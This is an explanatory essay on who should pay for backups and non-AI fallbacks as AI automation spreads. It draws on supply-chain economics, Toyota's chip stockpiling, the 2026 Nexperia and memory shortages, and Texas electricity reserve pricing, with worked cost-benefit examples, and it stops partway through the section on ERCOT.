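# Who pays for backups when AI automation makes them look wasteful

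## Why a backup can pay for society and not for the firm

A backup is any spare stock, equipment, supplier or staff that an organisation keeps in case the main one fails. Redundancy means having backups. Hospitals keep generators, manufacturers keep stocks of parts, and grid operators pay power stations to stand ready. Backups cost money every year but go unused unless something fails. Whether to pay for them is an old question, and automation with artificial intelligence (AI) raises it in new places, because keeping the previous way of doing a job looks wasteful when an AI system works well.

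When operators run a water plant themselves with conventional controls, their daily work keeps them able to do so at no extra cost. Once the utility puts an AI system in charge of the pumps and chemical dosing, it must decide whether to keep paying for trained operators, older control equipment and regular drills that it seldom needs. Water utilities can already buy AI control. RLCore, a vendor, announced RLTune at an American water-industry conference in 2026 and described it as a learning layer that runs alongside a plant's existing controls. While those controls stay in place, the plant has most of a backup. The utility faces a harder decision later, when the old equipment wears out or the people who understand it retire.

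In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, representing seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as those at a dam or a treatment works. The agencies advise owners of critical infrastructure to make sure that any process under AI control can revert to traditional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds of poor performance at which the plant switches back. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. A plant that followed this advice would have a non-AI fallback, meaning a tested way to keep a service running, perhaps at a lower level, with no AI system working.

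All of the advice is voluntary, and owners who follow it have to pay for it themselves. The guidance from CISA and its partners includes a hypothetical business case that shows how an owner might weigh the costs and benefits of an AI system that predicts generator failures. Its targets are a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs. It lists the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment's owners as stakeholders, but not the customers, who would bear much of the damage if the generator stopped. The damage that a firm's failure does to others is called the external loss, and it is the main reason a backup can be a bad purchase for the firm but a good one for society as a whole.

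### When a backup is worth its cost

A backup is worth having if its yearly cost, *c*, is less than the probability of a failure during the year, *p*, times the loss that the backup would prevent, *L*:

*c* < *p* × *L*

The firm and society apply the same rule, but the firm counts only its own loss, while society also counts the external loss.

Suppose a non-AI fallback would cost the water utility $2 million a year, and the AI system has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. A failure would cost the utility $60 million in repairs, penalties and lost revenue, and it would cost households, hospitals and businesses another $140 million. Assume for simplicity that the fallback would prevent all of this damage. The utility could then expect to save $1.2 million a year (2% of $60 million), which is less than the fallback costs, so it declines. Society as a whole could expect to save $4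 million a year (2% of $200 million), which is twice what the fallback costs. For the utility to break even, someone else would have to contribute $0.8 million a year, well below the $2.8 million a year that the fallback would be expected to save everyone else.

If a better AI system cuts the chance of failure to 0.8% and the losses stay the same, the fallback saves society only $1.6 million a year. It costs more than that, so it really is wasteful, and a regulator who required it would make people poorer.

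The losses may grow, though, because users drop their own precautions when a service rarely fails. A food factory, for example, gets rid of its storage tank. The utility also lets go of the engineers who could have restarted the plant quickly. If these changes double both losses, a failure costs $400 million in all, and the fallback saves society $3.2 million a year. The utility's share of that saving is $0.96 million, which leaves $1.04 million of the fallback's annual cost for someone else to fund.

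| Situation | Chance of failure in a year | Total loss in a failure | Yearly saving to the utility | Yearly saving to society | Yearly cost of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI system | 2% | $200m | $1.2m | $4m | $2m |
| Better AI, same losses | 0.8% | $200m | $0.48m | $1.6m | $2m |
| Better AI, doubled losses | 0.8% | $400m | $0.96m | $3.2m | $2m |

The break-even point is closer to the middle row than to the last. At a failure rate of 0.8%, society gains from the fallback once the total loss passes $250 million, a rise of a quarter. So the argument for keeping it requires dependence to grow, though not to double, and anyone who makes the argument should be able to show evidence of that growth.

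The probability of a failure is harder to check than the losses. Ordinary supply problems happen often enough for a firm to learn from its own records. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) cites McKinsey Global Institute interviews in which supply-chain experts estimated that a given company has a disruption of one to two weeks every two years, and one of one to two months every 3.7 years. But a failure with a yearly chance of 0.8% happens about once in 125 years. A utility with that risk has a 92% chance of going ten years without a failure, and at a yearly risk of 2% the chance is still 82%. Ten years without a failure therefore tell a utility little about which row of the table it is in, and new AI systems have not been in use that long.

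### When the backup fails too

The rule assumes that the backup works when the main system does not. A common-cause failure is one event that disables the main system and its backup together, or many firms at once. A manual control room is little help if its screens depend on the same network connection as the AI system. The same is true of a second AI supplier if both suppliers rent computers in the same data centre.

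Correcting the arithmetic means multiplying the saving by the probability that the backup works when the main system has failed. In the last row of the table, the backup saves society $3.2 million a year if it always works, so it is worth its $2 million cost only if it works in more than 62.5% of failures. A backup that nobody has tested may not work that often.

The model of Grossman and colleagues shows how much the choice of backup matters. It distinguishes problems at a single supplier, such as a strike or a failed prototype, from shocks that stop every supplier in a country, such as an epidemic. In the baseline simulation, a country has a 90% chance of being open for business, and each supplier in an open country has a 70% chance of delivering. These values are illustrative, not estimates of real risks. A firm with one supplier then gets its input 63% of the time. A second supplier in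 the same country would raise that to about 82%, and a second supplier in another country would raise it to about 86%. Adding more suppliers in the first country could never raise the figure above 90%, because a shock to the country stops them all.

The same reasoning applies to a group of firms that depend on one AI supplier. Each firm may have a low chance of failure and may plan to borrow staff or buy supplies from its neighbours in an emergency. But if the AI supplier's system goes down everywhere at once, the neighbours will need their own staff.

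### Why firms keep too few backups

External loss is enough to produce the utility's refusal in the example, even though its managers are careful and have counted every dollar their own firm would lose. The size of the external loss depends on what customers can do instead. Calvó López and Golub point out in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains* that whole economies can adapt more easily than single companies because they have more possible substitutes. A water utility's customers have only one set of pipes and can't switch, but when a shop loses its card reader, its customers can go across the street, and the shop bears most of the damage. Assuming a large external loss for every firm that automates would therefore lead to a lot of needless spending.

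Firms that sell preparedness to others face a further problem, because they pay for the spare capacity while their buyers take part of the gain. *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) models suppliers that must install capacity before they know how much their buyers will want or what their other inputs will cost. Buyers can order in advance at an agreed price or wait and buy on the spot market at that day's price. Extra capacity lowers the cost of producing each further unit, and the spot price falls too because suppliers set it at a fixed percentage above that cost. Building more capacity therefore passes some of the saving to buyers, while building less lets a supplier raise its prices when goods run short.

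The result appears in two equations. Let *K* be a supplier's capacity and *r* the price of capacity. Let *L* now stand for the inputs that the supplier can adjust at short notice, *w* for their price, and α for their weight in production. E means the expected value. A planner who wants the greatest total benefit, and who knows no more about the future than the firms do, would choose capacity so that

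α*rK* = (1 − α)E[*wL*]

The suppliers themselves choose capacity so that

α*rK* = (1 − α)E[*wL*] + E[(∂*p*/∂*K*)*Y*]

Here *Y* is the quantity that the supplier sells on the spot market, and ∂*p*/∂*K* is the change in the spot price *p* as capacity grows. Since more capacity lowers the price, the added term is negative, and suppliers build less than the planner would. Advance orders could in principle close this gap, but suppliers in the model offer no discount for them, so buyers order ahead only what they would need at the lowest possible demand and buy the rest on the spot market.

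The planner in this model does not prepare for everything either. Capacity for the worst conceivable year would cost more than it saved, and in some years the planner's suppliers also face high costs. Capponi and colleagues found that firms build less capacity than even this planner would. The shortfall shrinks when more suppliers compete, when buyers can easily swap one input for another, and when suppliers can expand production quickly. The economists also name forces that counteract it. A firm may hold spare capacity to deter new competitors, and large buyers may order ahead or spread their purchases to weaken their suppliers' power over prices. A contractor that kept manual operators on call for several utilities would be like the suppliers in this model. It would pay the operators' wages in quiet years, and competition would limit what it could charge in bad ones.

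The hold-up problem is closely related to this mechanism. One party makes an investment that is useful mainly to one partner, and the two bargain over the gains only after the money is spent. Suppose that the contractor could spend $1 million on training for one utility's plant and create benefits worth $1.5 million. If it expects the utility to bargain for 40% of the benefits, leaving it with $0.9 million, it does not train anyone. A contract that sets the price beforehand solves the problem if the two sides can describe in advance what they will need. A firm's position in the supply chain also matters. Grossman, Helpman and Sabal (2023), in *Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains*, studied a government that can subsidise investment in resilience but not purchases between firms. They found that it should give larger subsidies to firms near the start of a chain than to firms near its end, as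 long as buyers' bargaining power does not increase along the chain.

Supply chains can recover too slowly from disruptions even when prices are fixed in advance. In the model in *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains* (Ferrari and Pesaresi, 2026), suppliers commit to their terms before they meet a buyer, which removes the hold-up problem, but specialisation still makes recovery too slow. A supplier can tailor its product closely to some buyers, which makes it more valuable to them but useless to others. Buyers of highly specialised inputs then need longer to find a replacement when they lose a supplier.

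The running example is the battery of an electric car, here with invented numbers. A specialised battery fits 70% of car makers and adds $12,000 to the value of a car. A standard battery fits 90% and adds $9,000. If the battery maker keeps the whole value of its product, it expects $8,400 from the specialised design and $8,100 from the standard one, so it specialises. But a car also needs tyres, cameras and other parts, worth perhaps $20,000 together, which are useless in a car without a battery. With those parts included, the expected value is $22,400 for the specialised design and $26,100 for the standard one. The battery maker ignores what the makers of tyres and cameras lose when production stops, a problem that would not arise if a product had only one input. No price between the battery maker and the car maker can correct this, because the damage occurs when the two do not trade.

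Ferrari and Pesaresi conclude that the weakest link in a supply chain can be one of its most reliable inputs, which bears on the last row of the table above. They define the weakest link as the input most likely to both fail and have no replacement. Suppliers of inputs that seldom fail have more reason to specialise, which makes those inputs harder to replace. Their model is about parts, not AI, but a utility that rebuilds its plant around one very dependable AI system is in a similar position, because it accepts being hard to rescue on the grounds that the system seldom fails. One remedy they examine is a compatibility standard, like the European Union's rule on USB-C chargers, which would keep replacements available.

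Limited liability is a separate cause, because a company's owners can lose only what they have invested in it. Even if the law made the utility in the first row of the table pay for the entire $200 million of damage, owners with only $90 million at stake could lose no more than that. Since 2% of $90 million is $1.8 million a year, they would still decline to spend $2 million on a backup. In this example, liability gives owners enough reason to buy the backup only if they have more than $100 million to lose.

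British energy retailers may offer an example. More than 30 of them failed in 2021 and 2022, when wholesale gas prices rose fast and they had not bought enough gas in advance at fixed prices. Capponi and colleagues cite the failures as a danger of relying on spot markets. The failures also fit the logic of limited liability, since an owner who doesn't buy ahead keeps the savings in good years and can leave creditors and others with much of the loss in a bad one. The failures alone do not prove that the owners reasoned this way, and some may have misjudged the market.

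Firms may also expect the state to rescue them. If the utility's managers believe the government would cover half of its $60 million loss, the fallback is worth $0.6 million a year to them instead of $1.2 million. This belief is most plausible for essential services, which no government can allow to stay shut, and for common-cause failures, in which many firms fail together and none looks more to blame than the others. Those failures also cause the largest external losses. It is difficult to measure how much the expectation of a rescue changes firms' decisions, because firms don't include it in their budgets.

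Finally, managers often answer for shorter periods than the risk covers. A manager who scraps the fallback saves $2 million a year and can show the saving at once. With a 2% yearly risk, the chance of no failure during a three-year term is 94%, and with the better AI system it is almost 98%. A bonus that depends on yearly costs therefore rewards a gamble that usually succeeds, and a successor deals with any later failure. Longer contracts and better bonus schemes would remove only part of the problem, although critics of business often put this cause first. Capponi and colleagues assumed managers with no short-term bias, and their suppliers still built too little.

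### When firms keep too many backups

Economic theory gives reasons to expect too many backups as well as too few. In the model of Grossman and colleagues, each firm makes its own variety of a consumer good from one critical input. It can buy the input at home, buy it more cheaply but at greater risk abroad, or pay to set up a supplier in both places. A firm with two suppliers stays open in more emergencies. This benefits its customers, but the firm captures only part of that benefit in its price, which is a reason to expect too little diversification. However, some of the firm's emergency sales would otherwise have gone to rivals that were also open. The profit on those sales is a gain to the firm but only a transfer between companies for society, which gives firms a reason to spend more on second suppliers than is worthwhile for society.

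Which effect is larger depends on how buyers respond to prices. Economists often assume, largely for convenience, that a 1% rise in a product's price always reduces its sales by the same percentage, whatever its price. Under this assumption, called constant elasticity, the benefit that the firm fails to collect from its customers equals the profit it takes from its rivals, so the two cancel out. The remaining distortion is that firms with a distinctive product charge more than it costs to make, so people buy too little of it even in normal times. Keeping more products on sale offsets some of that harm, so a subsidy for second suppliers is the right policy.

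For many consumer goods, it is more realistic to assume that buyers become more sensitive to price as it rises, so they accept a small increase but abandon the product after a large one. Few buyers would then have paid much more than they did, so the benefit the firm fails to capture is small compared with the sales it takes from rivals. Under this assumption, firms invest too much in staying open. If the government could also cancel the overpricing by subsidizing shoppers, it should discourage second suppliers. In one common version of this kind of demand, the correct tax equals the whole cost of setting up a supplier.

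Governments rarely have such subsidies for shoppers, and without them the best policy depends on how strongly purchases respond to price. Grossman and colleagues simulated an industry in which home and foreign suppliers were equally costly and equally risky. When a 1% rise in the price of the whole group of goods cut purchases by 1.2%, the best policy was still a tax on diversification. When it cut them by 1.7%, overpricing did more harm, and the best policy became a subsidy. In both cases the best correction was about a tenth as large as it would have been with shopper subsidies in place. A government unsure which case it faced would lose little by leaving such an industry alone.

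An online shop might keep a human order desk in case its AI ordering system fails. If the desk costs $2 million a year and brings in an expected $3 million of profit during outages, it is worth keeping for the shop. But if $2.5 million of that profit would otherwise have gone to other shops, and customers gain only $1 million from having one more place to buy, society gets $1.5 million of benefit for a $2 million cost. A subsidy would then make things worse.

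Sales records from past outages can show whether a firm is in the shop's situation or the utility's. If rivals' sales rose by about as much as the firm's fell, customers had somewhere else to go, and the firm already has a strong private reason to keep a backup. If customers went without, or paid far more for a poor substitute, others bore a large loss from the outage. Old records can mislead if rivals have since moved to the firm's AI supplier, because they may now go down in the same outage.

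This model also counts gains and losses only for firms and their customers. It leaves out other people harmed by a failure, such as patients in a hospital without water or drivers at a junction where the signals have gone dark. The finding that firms overinvest therefore applies best to competing consumer products whose failure hurts few people besides the buyers. It applies less well to a water utility, which has no rival to take sales from and which many people depend on without having a contract with it.

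## Just-in-time car production and the chip shortages

A carmaker that runs out of parts loses sales to its rivals, so it has a strong reason of its own to keep spares. Yet carmakers are known for keeping very few. Most use some version of just-in-time production, which Toyota developed in the decades after the Second World War.

### How just-in-time production works

In a traditional factory, planners forecast how many parts each department will need and order large batches in advance. Under just-in-time production, each stage makes or orders a part only when the next stage has used one. In Toyota's classic version, a card travels with every box of parts. When a worker on the assembly line opens the box, the card goes back to the supplier as an order for another. The number of cards limits the stock, and managers can withdraw cards to find out how little stock the line needs.

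Suppose a factory builds 1,000 cars a day, each with $10,000 of bought parts. Each day's worth of stock then ties up $10 million. Cutting the stock from 20 days to two frees $180 million, which saves $18 million a year if the firm's cost of capital is 10%, and the factory needs less storage space. The factory also finds faults sooner. If a supplier's machine slips out of adjustment, a factory working through 20 days of stock may not notice until 20,000 bad parts have piled up, compared with 2,000 for two days of stock. A Toyota spokesman said in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* (Shirouzu, Reuters, March 2021) that one goal of lean stock was to make the company sensitive to inefficiencies and risks in its supply chain.

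The system suited the risks that its designers faced. Toyota was short of cash after the war and sold small numbers of many models, so unwanted parts were a greater risk to it than a long interruption in supply. The usual interruptions were broken machines and late lorries, which a nearby supplier could put right in hours or days. Holding months of stock would have been expensive and prevented little disruption. Computer chips strengthened the case for holding stock, because they take months to make, often come from a single distant plant and have no quick substitute.

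### The 2011 earthquake and Toyota's chip stock

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan, causing a tsunami and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. The earthquake also stopped production for nearly three months at the Naka plant of Renesas Electronics, a leading maker of microcontrollers, the single-chip computers that control a car's brakes, steering and ignition. According to Shirouzu, Toyota estimated that the disaster might affect its supply of more than 1,200 parts and materials. Toyota needed about four months to restore normal production in Japan and six months elsewhere.

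Toyota responded by identifying its suppliers' suppliers. Fortune (2021) described the resulting database, Rescue, which maps thousands of points in the supply chain. Toyota's head of purchasing said it had cut the time needed to locate the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. Such a map also shows where a backup supplier could fail along with the main one, for instance when two makers of brake controls buy their chips from the same plant.

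The company also drew up a list of 500 priority items and required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long new orders took to arrive. It kept just-in-time delivery for the rest. Parts makers such as Denso, chip makers such as Renesas and chip traders held the stock. Four people at Toyota and in the chip business told Shirouzu that Toyota paid for it indirectly, by returning part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers each year to the firms that held chips. For example, a supplier that owed Toyota a $3 million price cut might keep $1 million of it, enough to hold $10 million of chips at a yearly cost of 10%. The actual amounts are not public, so suppliers may have borne some of the cost.

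This arrangement deals with a problem in the model of Capponi and colleagues, where suppliers pay for spare capacity and buyers take part of the gain. Toyota paid suppliers in advance to be ready, without a subsidy or a legal requirement. Chips are an easy case, though, because they keep for years on a shelf, whereas a utility can't store six months of skilled plant operation.

### How Toyota fared in 2021

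People stuck at home during the pandemic bought more electronics, which left chip makers with too little capacity when demand for cars recovered. By early 2021, Volkswagen, General Motors (GM), Ford, Honda and Stellantis had all slowed or stopped some production. Toyota announced in February that it expected no significant disruption, and it raised its profit forecast for the year by 54%. Fortune (2022) reported that Toyota outsold GM in the United States in 2021.

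Part of this advantage came from getting chips that would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Harman, which makes audio and display systems for cars, was short of some chips by November 2020, but its agreement with Toyota obliged it to serve Toyota first and to guarantee at least four months of supply. When a supplier stores chips before a shortage, the whole industry has more to use during it, but a promise to serve one customer first only changes who goes without. Some Americans who bought a Toyota in 2021 would presumably have bought a GM car if the dealer had one in stock. Toyota gained from the profit on those sales but society did not, as with the online shop's emergency sales in the previous section.

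Toyota had another advantage besides its stock of chips. It had designed and made some of its own microcontrollers for three decades, until it transferred the plant to Denso in 2019, and Shirouzu's informants attributed much of its success in the shortage to this knowledge. Toyota's case alone can't show how much each advantage mattered. Better evidence comes from a 2022 study of French firms by Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, which found that firms with low stocks or few alternative suppliers lost substantially more output during the Covid-19 supply disruptions.

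Toyota's protection ran out in the second half of 2021. In August it announced that it would build about 40% fewer vehicles in September than planned, because Covid-19 outbreaks had closed parts factories in South-East Asia while chips were still scarce. A stock of chips can't make up for other missing parts, and how long it lasts depends on the size of the chip shortfall. Four months of chips last four months if deliveries stop, eight months if they fall by half and 20 months if they fall by a fifth.

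### The Nexperia dispute and the shortage of 2026

The next disruption involved some of the cheapest chips in a car. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other basic components. It produced silicon wafers in Europe and sent most of them to China to be cut into chips, packaged and tested. About 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants for several weeks. Nexperia's European side then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. Honda, among others, had to suspend production at a plant in Mexico.

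Both halves of Nexperia needed much longer to replace each other than a typical stock of chips would last. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reported that the Chinese unit announced a new domestic supply of 12-inch wafers only after 330 days of disruption. Even Toyota's maximum stock of six months would have covered little more than half that time if deliveries had stopped completely. In July 2026, the European side was still adding capacity each week after months of scarce deliveries, according to *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026).

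By then, carmakers were also competing for chips with the builders of AI data centres. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, told an interviewer in November that the company was "totally oversubscribed" because some competitors had moved capacity away from basic chips (Claims Journal, *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain*, 2026). This was a slow common-cause failure, because the factories a carmaker might have used as a backup for Nexperia were shifting to more profitable work just when it needed them.

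Memory chips were even scarcer. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *AI数据中心挤占产能，全球车企再临缺芯风险* (2026) that data-centre operators were willing to pay up to ten times the normal price for hardware. The shortage had not caused widespread stoppages by early December, but Subaru had closed its only American plant for three days in October and November. GM had set up a $4.5 billion fund to pay suppliers in advance, and GM and Ford had agreed to buy memory directly from the chip maker Micron.

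### How far the losses spread

A carmaker can see its own lost production, but the losses of firms further along the supply chain are harder to trace. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced these losses after the 2011 earthquake, using a credit-reporting agency's records of the sales, suppliers and customers of about 750,000 Japanese firms. They identified 20,861 firms in the disaster area and grouped the other firms by how many trading links separated them from those firms. They then compared each group's sales growth in the following year with that of firms at least five links away. They excluded firms with headquarters in the four worst-hit prefectures to keep physical damage out of the comparison.

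Direct customers of stricken firms had sales growth 3.8 percentage points lower than the comparison group. The gap was 2.8 points for those customers' own customers and still 2.1 points for firms four links down the supply chain. Stricken firms also stopped buying, which cut growth by 3.1 points for their direct suppliers and 2.1 points for those suppliers' own suppliers.

The economists tested several other explanations. The groups had grown at similar rates before the earthquake. The effect also appeared in western Japan, where a largely separate electricity grid had no power shortage, and it disappeared when they replaced the real trading links with random ones. The effect was smaller among firms with only one plant, at 2.3 points for both direct customers and direct suppliers, so some of the main estimate may reflect damage to branch plants in the disaster area.

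Carvalho and colleagues then used a model of the economy to estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. They estimated that it would have lowered growth by only 0.21 points if firms in the disaster area had not traded with firms outside it. By this estimate, more than half of the damage to national output came through trading links. The share depends on how easily firms in the model can replace one input with another, which they estimated from the same data.

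In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 US disasters between 1978 and 2013, each of which caused more than $1 billion of damage in less than 30 days. They identified suppliers' customers from company accounts, since listed firms must name any customer that provides more than 10% of their sales. When a disaster hit one supplier, sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points at customers more than 300 miles away. Sales did not later rise above normal to make up for the loss, and the customers' shares fell by about 1%.

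Nearly all of this effect came from suppliers whose products were hard to replace, judged by their patents, research spending or type of goods. This supports Ferrari and Pesaresi's argument about specialised inputs. In total, each dollar of sales that suppliers lost cost their customers another $2.40. A supplier that considered only its own sales would count about 29% of the combined loss.

That figure is a rough estimate of the external loss, and probably too high. It measures sales rather than profits, and because the price of a finished product includes its parts, adding the two kinds of sales counts some value twice. Rivals may also have made some of the sales that the customers lost. Customers can also protect themselves by holding their own stock, but a stricken firm's suppliers cannot, because extra parts are no help when their buyer has closed.

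### When shortages start to cascade

In the Japanese study, losses shrank with each further link from the disaster area. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) examines when losses would grow instead. Each firm in its model makes one product from several inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcest input limits output, as a missing chip can hold up a whole car. Each firm's productivity rises or falls at random each period, independently of the others. Firms order enough inputs to maintain a safety stock. A supplier that cannot fill all its orders fills the same fraction of each customer's order, and those customers may then fail to fill their own orders.

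The economists derived a formula for a simplified case in which firms have many suppliers and most of their stock spoils in each period. Let σ be the typical size of the shocks and *K* the number of inputs that each firm needs. Let *S* be the stock on hand at the start of a period, so that *S* = 2 means enough for this period and one more. In a typical period, the unluckiest of a firm's *K* suppliers has its output multiplied by about exp(−2σ√ln *K*), while the stock multiplies what the firm can make from its scarcest input by *S*. The worst shortage therefore changes from one period to the next by the factor

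γ = *S* × exp(−2σ√ln *K*)

If γ is above 1, stocks absorb the shortage. If it is below 1, the worst-hit firms produce less in each period and pass on a larger shortage, until production stops everywhere. The critical shock size is the one at which γ equals 1:

σ<sub>c</sub> = ln *S* / (2√ln *K*)

With six inputs and *S* = 2, the critical size is about 0.26, meaning shocks that typically change a firm's productivity by about a quarter. It rises to 0.52 when *S* = 4 and to 0.78 when *S* = 8. Each doubling of the stock adds the same amount of protection, so the first spare units add the most. When shocks are large enough, no amount of stock prevents a collapse, partly because producing the stock uses up inputs.

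Alternative suppliers also raise the critical size. If a firm can choose among *M* suppliers for each input, the critical size grows roughly with the square root of *M* while *M* is small. Once *M* exceeds ln *K* / ln 2, where *K* is the number of inputs, cascades practically disappear. For ten inputs the threshold is 3.3, so four suppliers per input are enough. This holds only if suppliers fail independently and firms can switch before their stocks run out, and chip buyers in 2026 could not count on either condition.

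An economy just past the critical point can look healthy for a long time. In the simplified case, it collapses after roughly σ<sub>c</sub> / (σ − σ<sub>c</sub>) periods. Shocks 10% above the critical size cause a collapse after about 10 periods, and shocks 1% above it cause one after about 100.

The model leaves out some of the ways real economies cope with shortages, such as rising prices and product redesigns. Japan's industrial output fell by 13.4% in April 2011 but was growing at its earlier rate again within a year. An earlier version of the earthquake study by Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading links. Martin and colleagues also leave out the cost of holding stock. They argue that competition pushes firms to cut stocks until the economy is close to the critical point, but their equations assume a level of stock rather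 than derive it. The model explains how one firm's stock protects others, but it does not show that firms hold too little.

### Whether carmakers keep too little stock

Broad American figures do not suggest that the shortages led firms to keep larger stocks. According to the US Census Bureau, businesses held stock worth about 1.4 months of sales in 2019, less than 1.3 months in 2021 and nearly 1.4 months again in 2023. These totals include unsold goods of every kind, so they could hide a larger reserve of a few critical parts. But 观察者网 reported in December 2026 that most carmakers still lacked adequate stocks and backup suppliers. The chief executive of the chip maker Texas Instruments had said that summer that car customers had run their stocks down to very low levels.

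Low stocks do not prove that firms invest too little. In the same article, Christian Grimmelt of the consultancy AlixPartners pointed out that high financing costs had made stock more expensive to hold. Adding a second chip supplier is also expensive, because chips for cars must pass long safety and durability tests.

A rough calculation still suggests that many carmakers would gain from holding cheap chips. Suppose a company builds a million cars a year, each with $300 of chips that are hard to replace. Four months of stock would cost $100 million to buy and perhaps $15 million a year to hold, including chips that become obsolete. If the stock saved the production of 100,000 cars in a shortage, at a profit of $3,000 each, it would pay for itself if the chance of such a shortage was at least 5% a year. Chip supplies to carmakers failed on a large scale in 2011, 2021 and 2025, and ran short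 again in 2026, although not every company suffered each time. On these invented but plausible numbers, a carmaker that holds no stock is making a mistake and bears the cost itself. It may not know which chips it depends on, or its managers may not expect to be in their jobs when the next shortage comes. A better map of its suppliers would help such a firm more than a subsidy.

If the same chips cost four times as much, the stock pays for itself only when shortages come at least once every five years. Partly for this reason, a firm that waits until a shortage begins may reasonably decide not to build a stock.

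Firms also learn less from losses that they can pass on. Toyota bore much of the losses from the 2011 earthquake itself, through months of lost production, and changed its purchasing. During the 2021 chip shortage, American consumers had money to spend because of government stimulus, and new-car prices reached record highs. Buyers therefore paid for part of the shortage, which reduced the losses of the carmakers whose low stocks had contributed to it. Workers on halted lines and suppliers that lost orders also bore some of the losses.

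Passing costs on to car buyers was harder in 2026 because the average new car in the United States already cost more than $50,000 and interest rates were high. Higher memory prices added about €2 billion to the costs of Bosch, the German parts maker, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026). Chiang (2026), in *Denso sees profits hit by memory costs, seeks price pass-through*, reports that Denso's profits fell and that the company planned to pass on some of the increase and secure supplies through long-term contracts. The Chinese carmaker BYD raised the price of its driver-assistance system by 20%, according to Morales (2026), in *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars*. GM's advance payments fit the idea that firms prepare more when they bear the loss, but GM may equally be responding to high prices, in which case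 the payments will end when prices fall.

The argument that companies underinvest in backups is stronger further up the supply chain. When a maker of diodes that sell for a few cents stops production, it loses little revenue, but its customers may lose sales of whole cars. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reported the company's losses for 2025. Most of that sum reflected the loss of its Chinese subsidiaries, not missed sales, and its revenue for the year fell by only about 1%. A supplier in that position has little reason to pay for a second packaging plant to protect its customers' production. Carmakers could pay for one, as Toyota paid for its chip stock, but each would prefer that a rival pay, since a second plant would keep diodes coming for all of them.

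## Electricity reserves in Texas and the eastern United States

Electricity users, like the carmakers, have reason to let others pay for a backup, because a spare power station protects everyone on the grid, including people who did not pay for it. Texas and the eastern United States have paid for this protection in different ways, and each has since had a severe winter storm.

### Why a grid needs plants that mostly wait

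The supply of electricity has to match demand every second. American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles per second, and this frequency falls when customers draw more power than the plants produce. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which reduces supply further, and the whole grid can go dark. Operators prevent this by cutting off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. They usually have to cut off whole neighbourhoods, because the switches they control are on lines that serve thousands of homes. A household that had paid extra for reliability would lose power along with its neighbours, so few households would pay. But operators can disconnect factories and other large users one at a time, and some of them accept payment for this, which is called demand response.

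Operating reserves cover the next few seconds to about half an hour, using plants, batteries and demand response that can react quickly when a large generator fails or the wind drops. Capacity is the total generation available to meet the year's highest demand, and adding more takes years. A region with plenty of capacity can still run short of operating reserves on an evening when too few of its plants have warmed up.

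How much reserve capacity to buy depends on the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers would pay to avoid losing one megawatt-hour of electricity. An average American home uses a megawatt-hour in about five weeks. Economists estimate the value from surveys and from the output that firms lose in blackouts. A 2024 study of the Texas grid by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, put it at about $35,000 per megawatt-hour, roughly a thousand times the usual wholesale price.

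Suppose an emergency plant costs $100,000 a year for each megawatt, plus $100 of fuel for each megawatt-hour, and that customers would be short of power for five hours a year without it. If customers value power at $35,000 per megawatt-hour, each megawatt saves them $175,000 a year, so the plant is worth building. But it earns money only in those five hours, so it needs a price of $20,100 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs. If the regulator caps the price at $5,000, each megawatt earns $24,500 a year after fuel and falls $75,500 short, a gap economists call the missing money.

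Regulators have good reasons to cap wholesale electricity prices. In a shortage, the owner of the last available plant could charge almost anything, and most households neither see the wholesale price nor react to it. Regulators can keep the cap and let prices rise earlier, when reserves are low but nobody has lost power yet. The alternative is a capacity payment, which pays a plant for being ready to supply power whether or not anyone calls on it. Capacity payments could also support non-AI fallbacks.

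### How Texas priced its reserves

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. In June 2014, according to King, in *Evolution and Value of the ERCOT Operating Reserve Demand Curve*, it began adding an amount to the energy price that grew as reserves shrank:

added price = probability of losing load × (value of lost load − current price)

If the probability of a blackout is 10%, the value of avoiding one is $5,000 per megawatt-hour and the current price is $100, the formula adds $490 and generators receive a total of $590 per megawatt-hour. The formula subtracts the current price because a megawatt-hour that prevents a blackout saves customers $5,000 but costs $100 to produce. Below a minimum level of reserves, the formula set the probability of a blackout at 100%, which raised the total price to $5,000.

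This approach spreads a plant's income over more hours. An added price of $490 over fifty hours brings in $24,500, as much as the emergency plant above earned in five hours at the cap. Plants standing by in reserve also received an added price, so owners could earn it without burning fuel.

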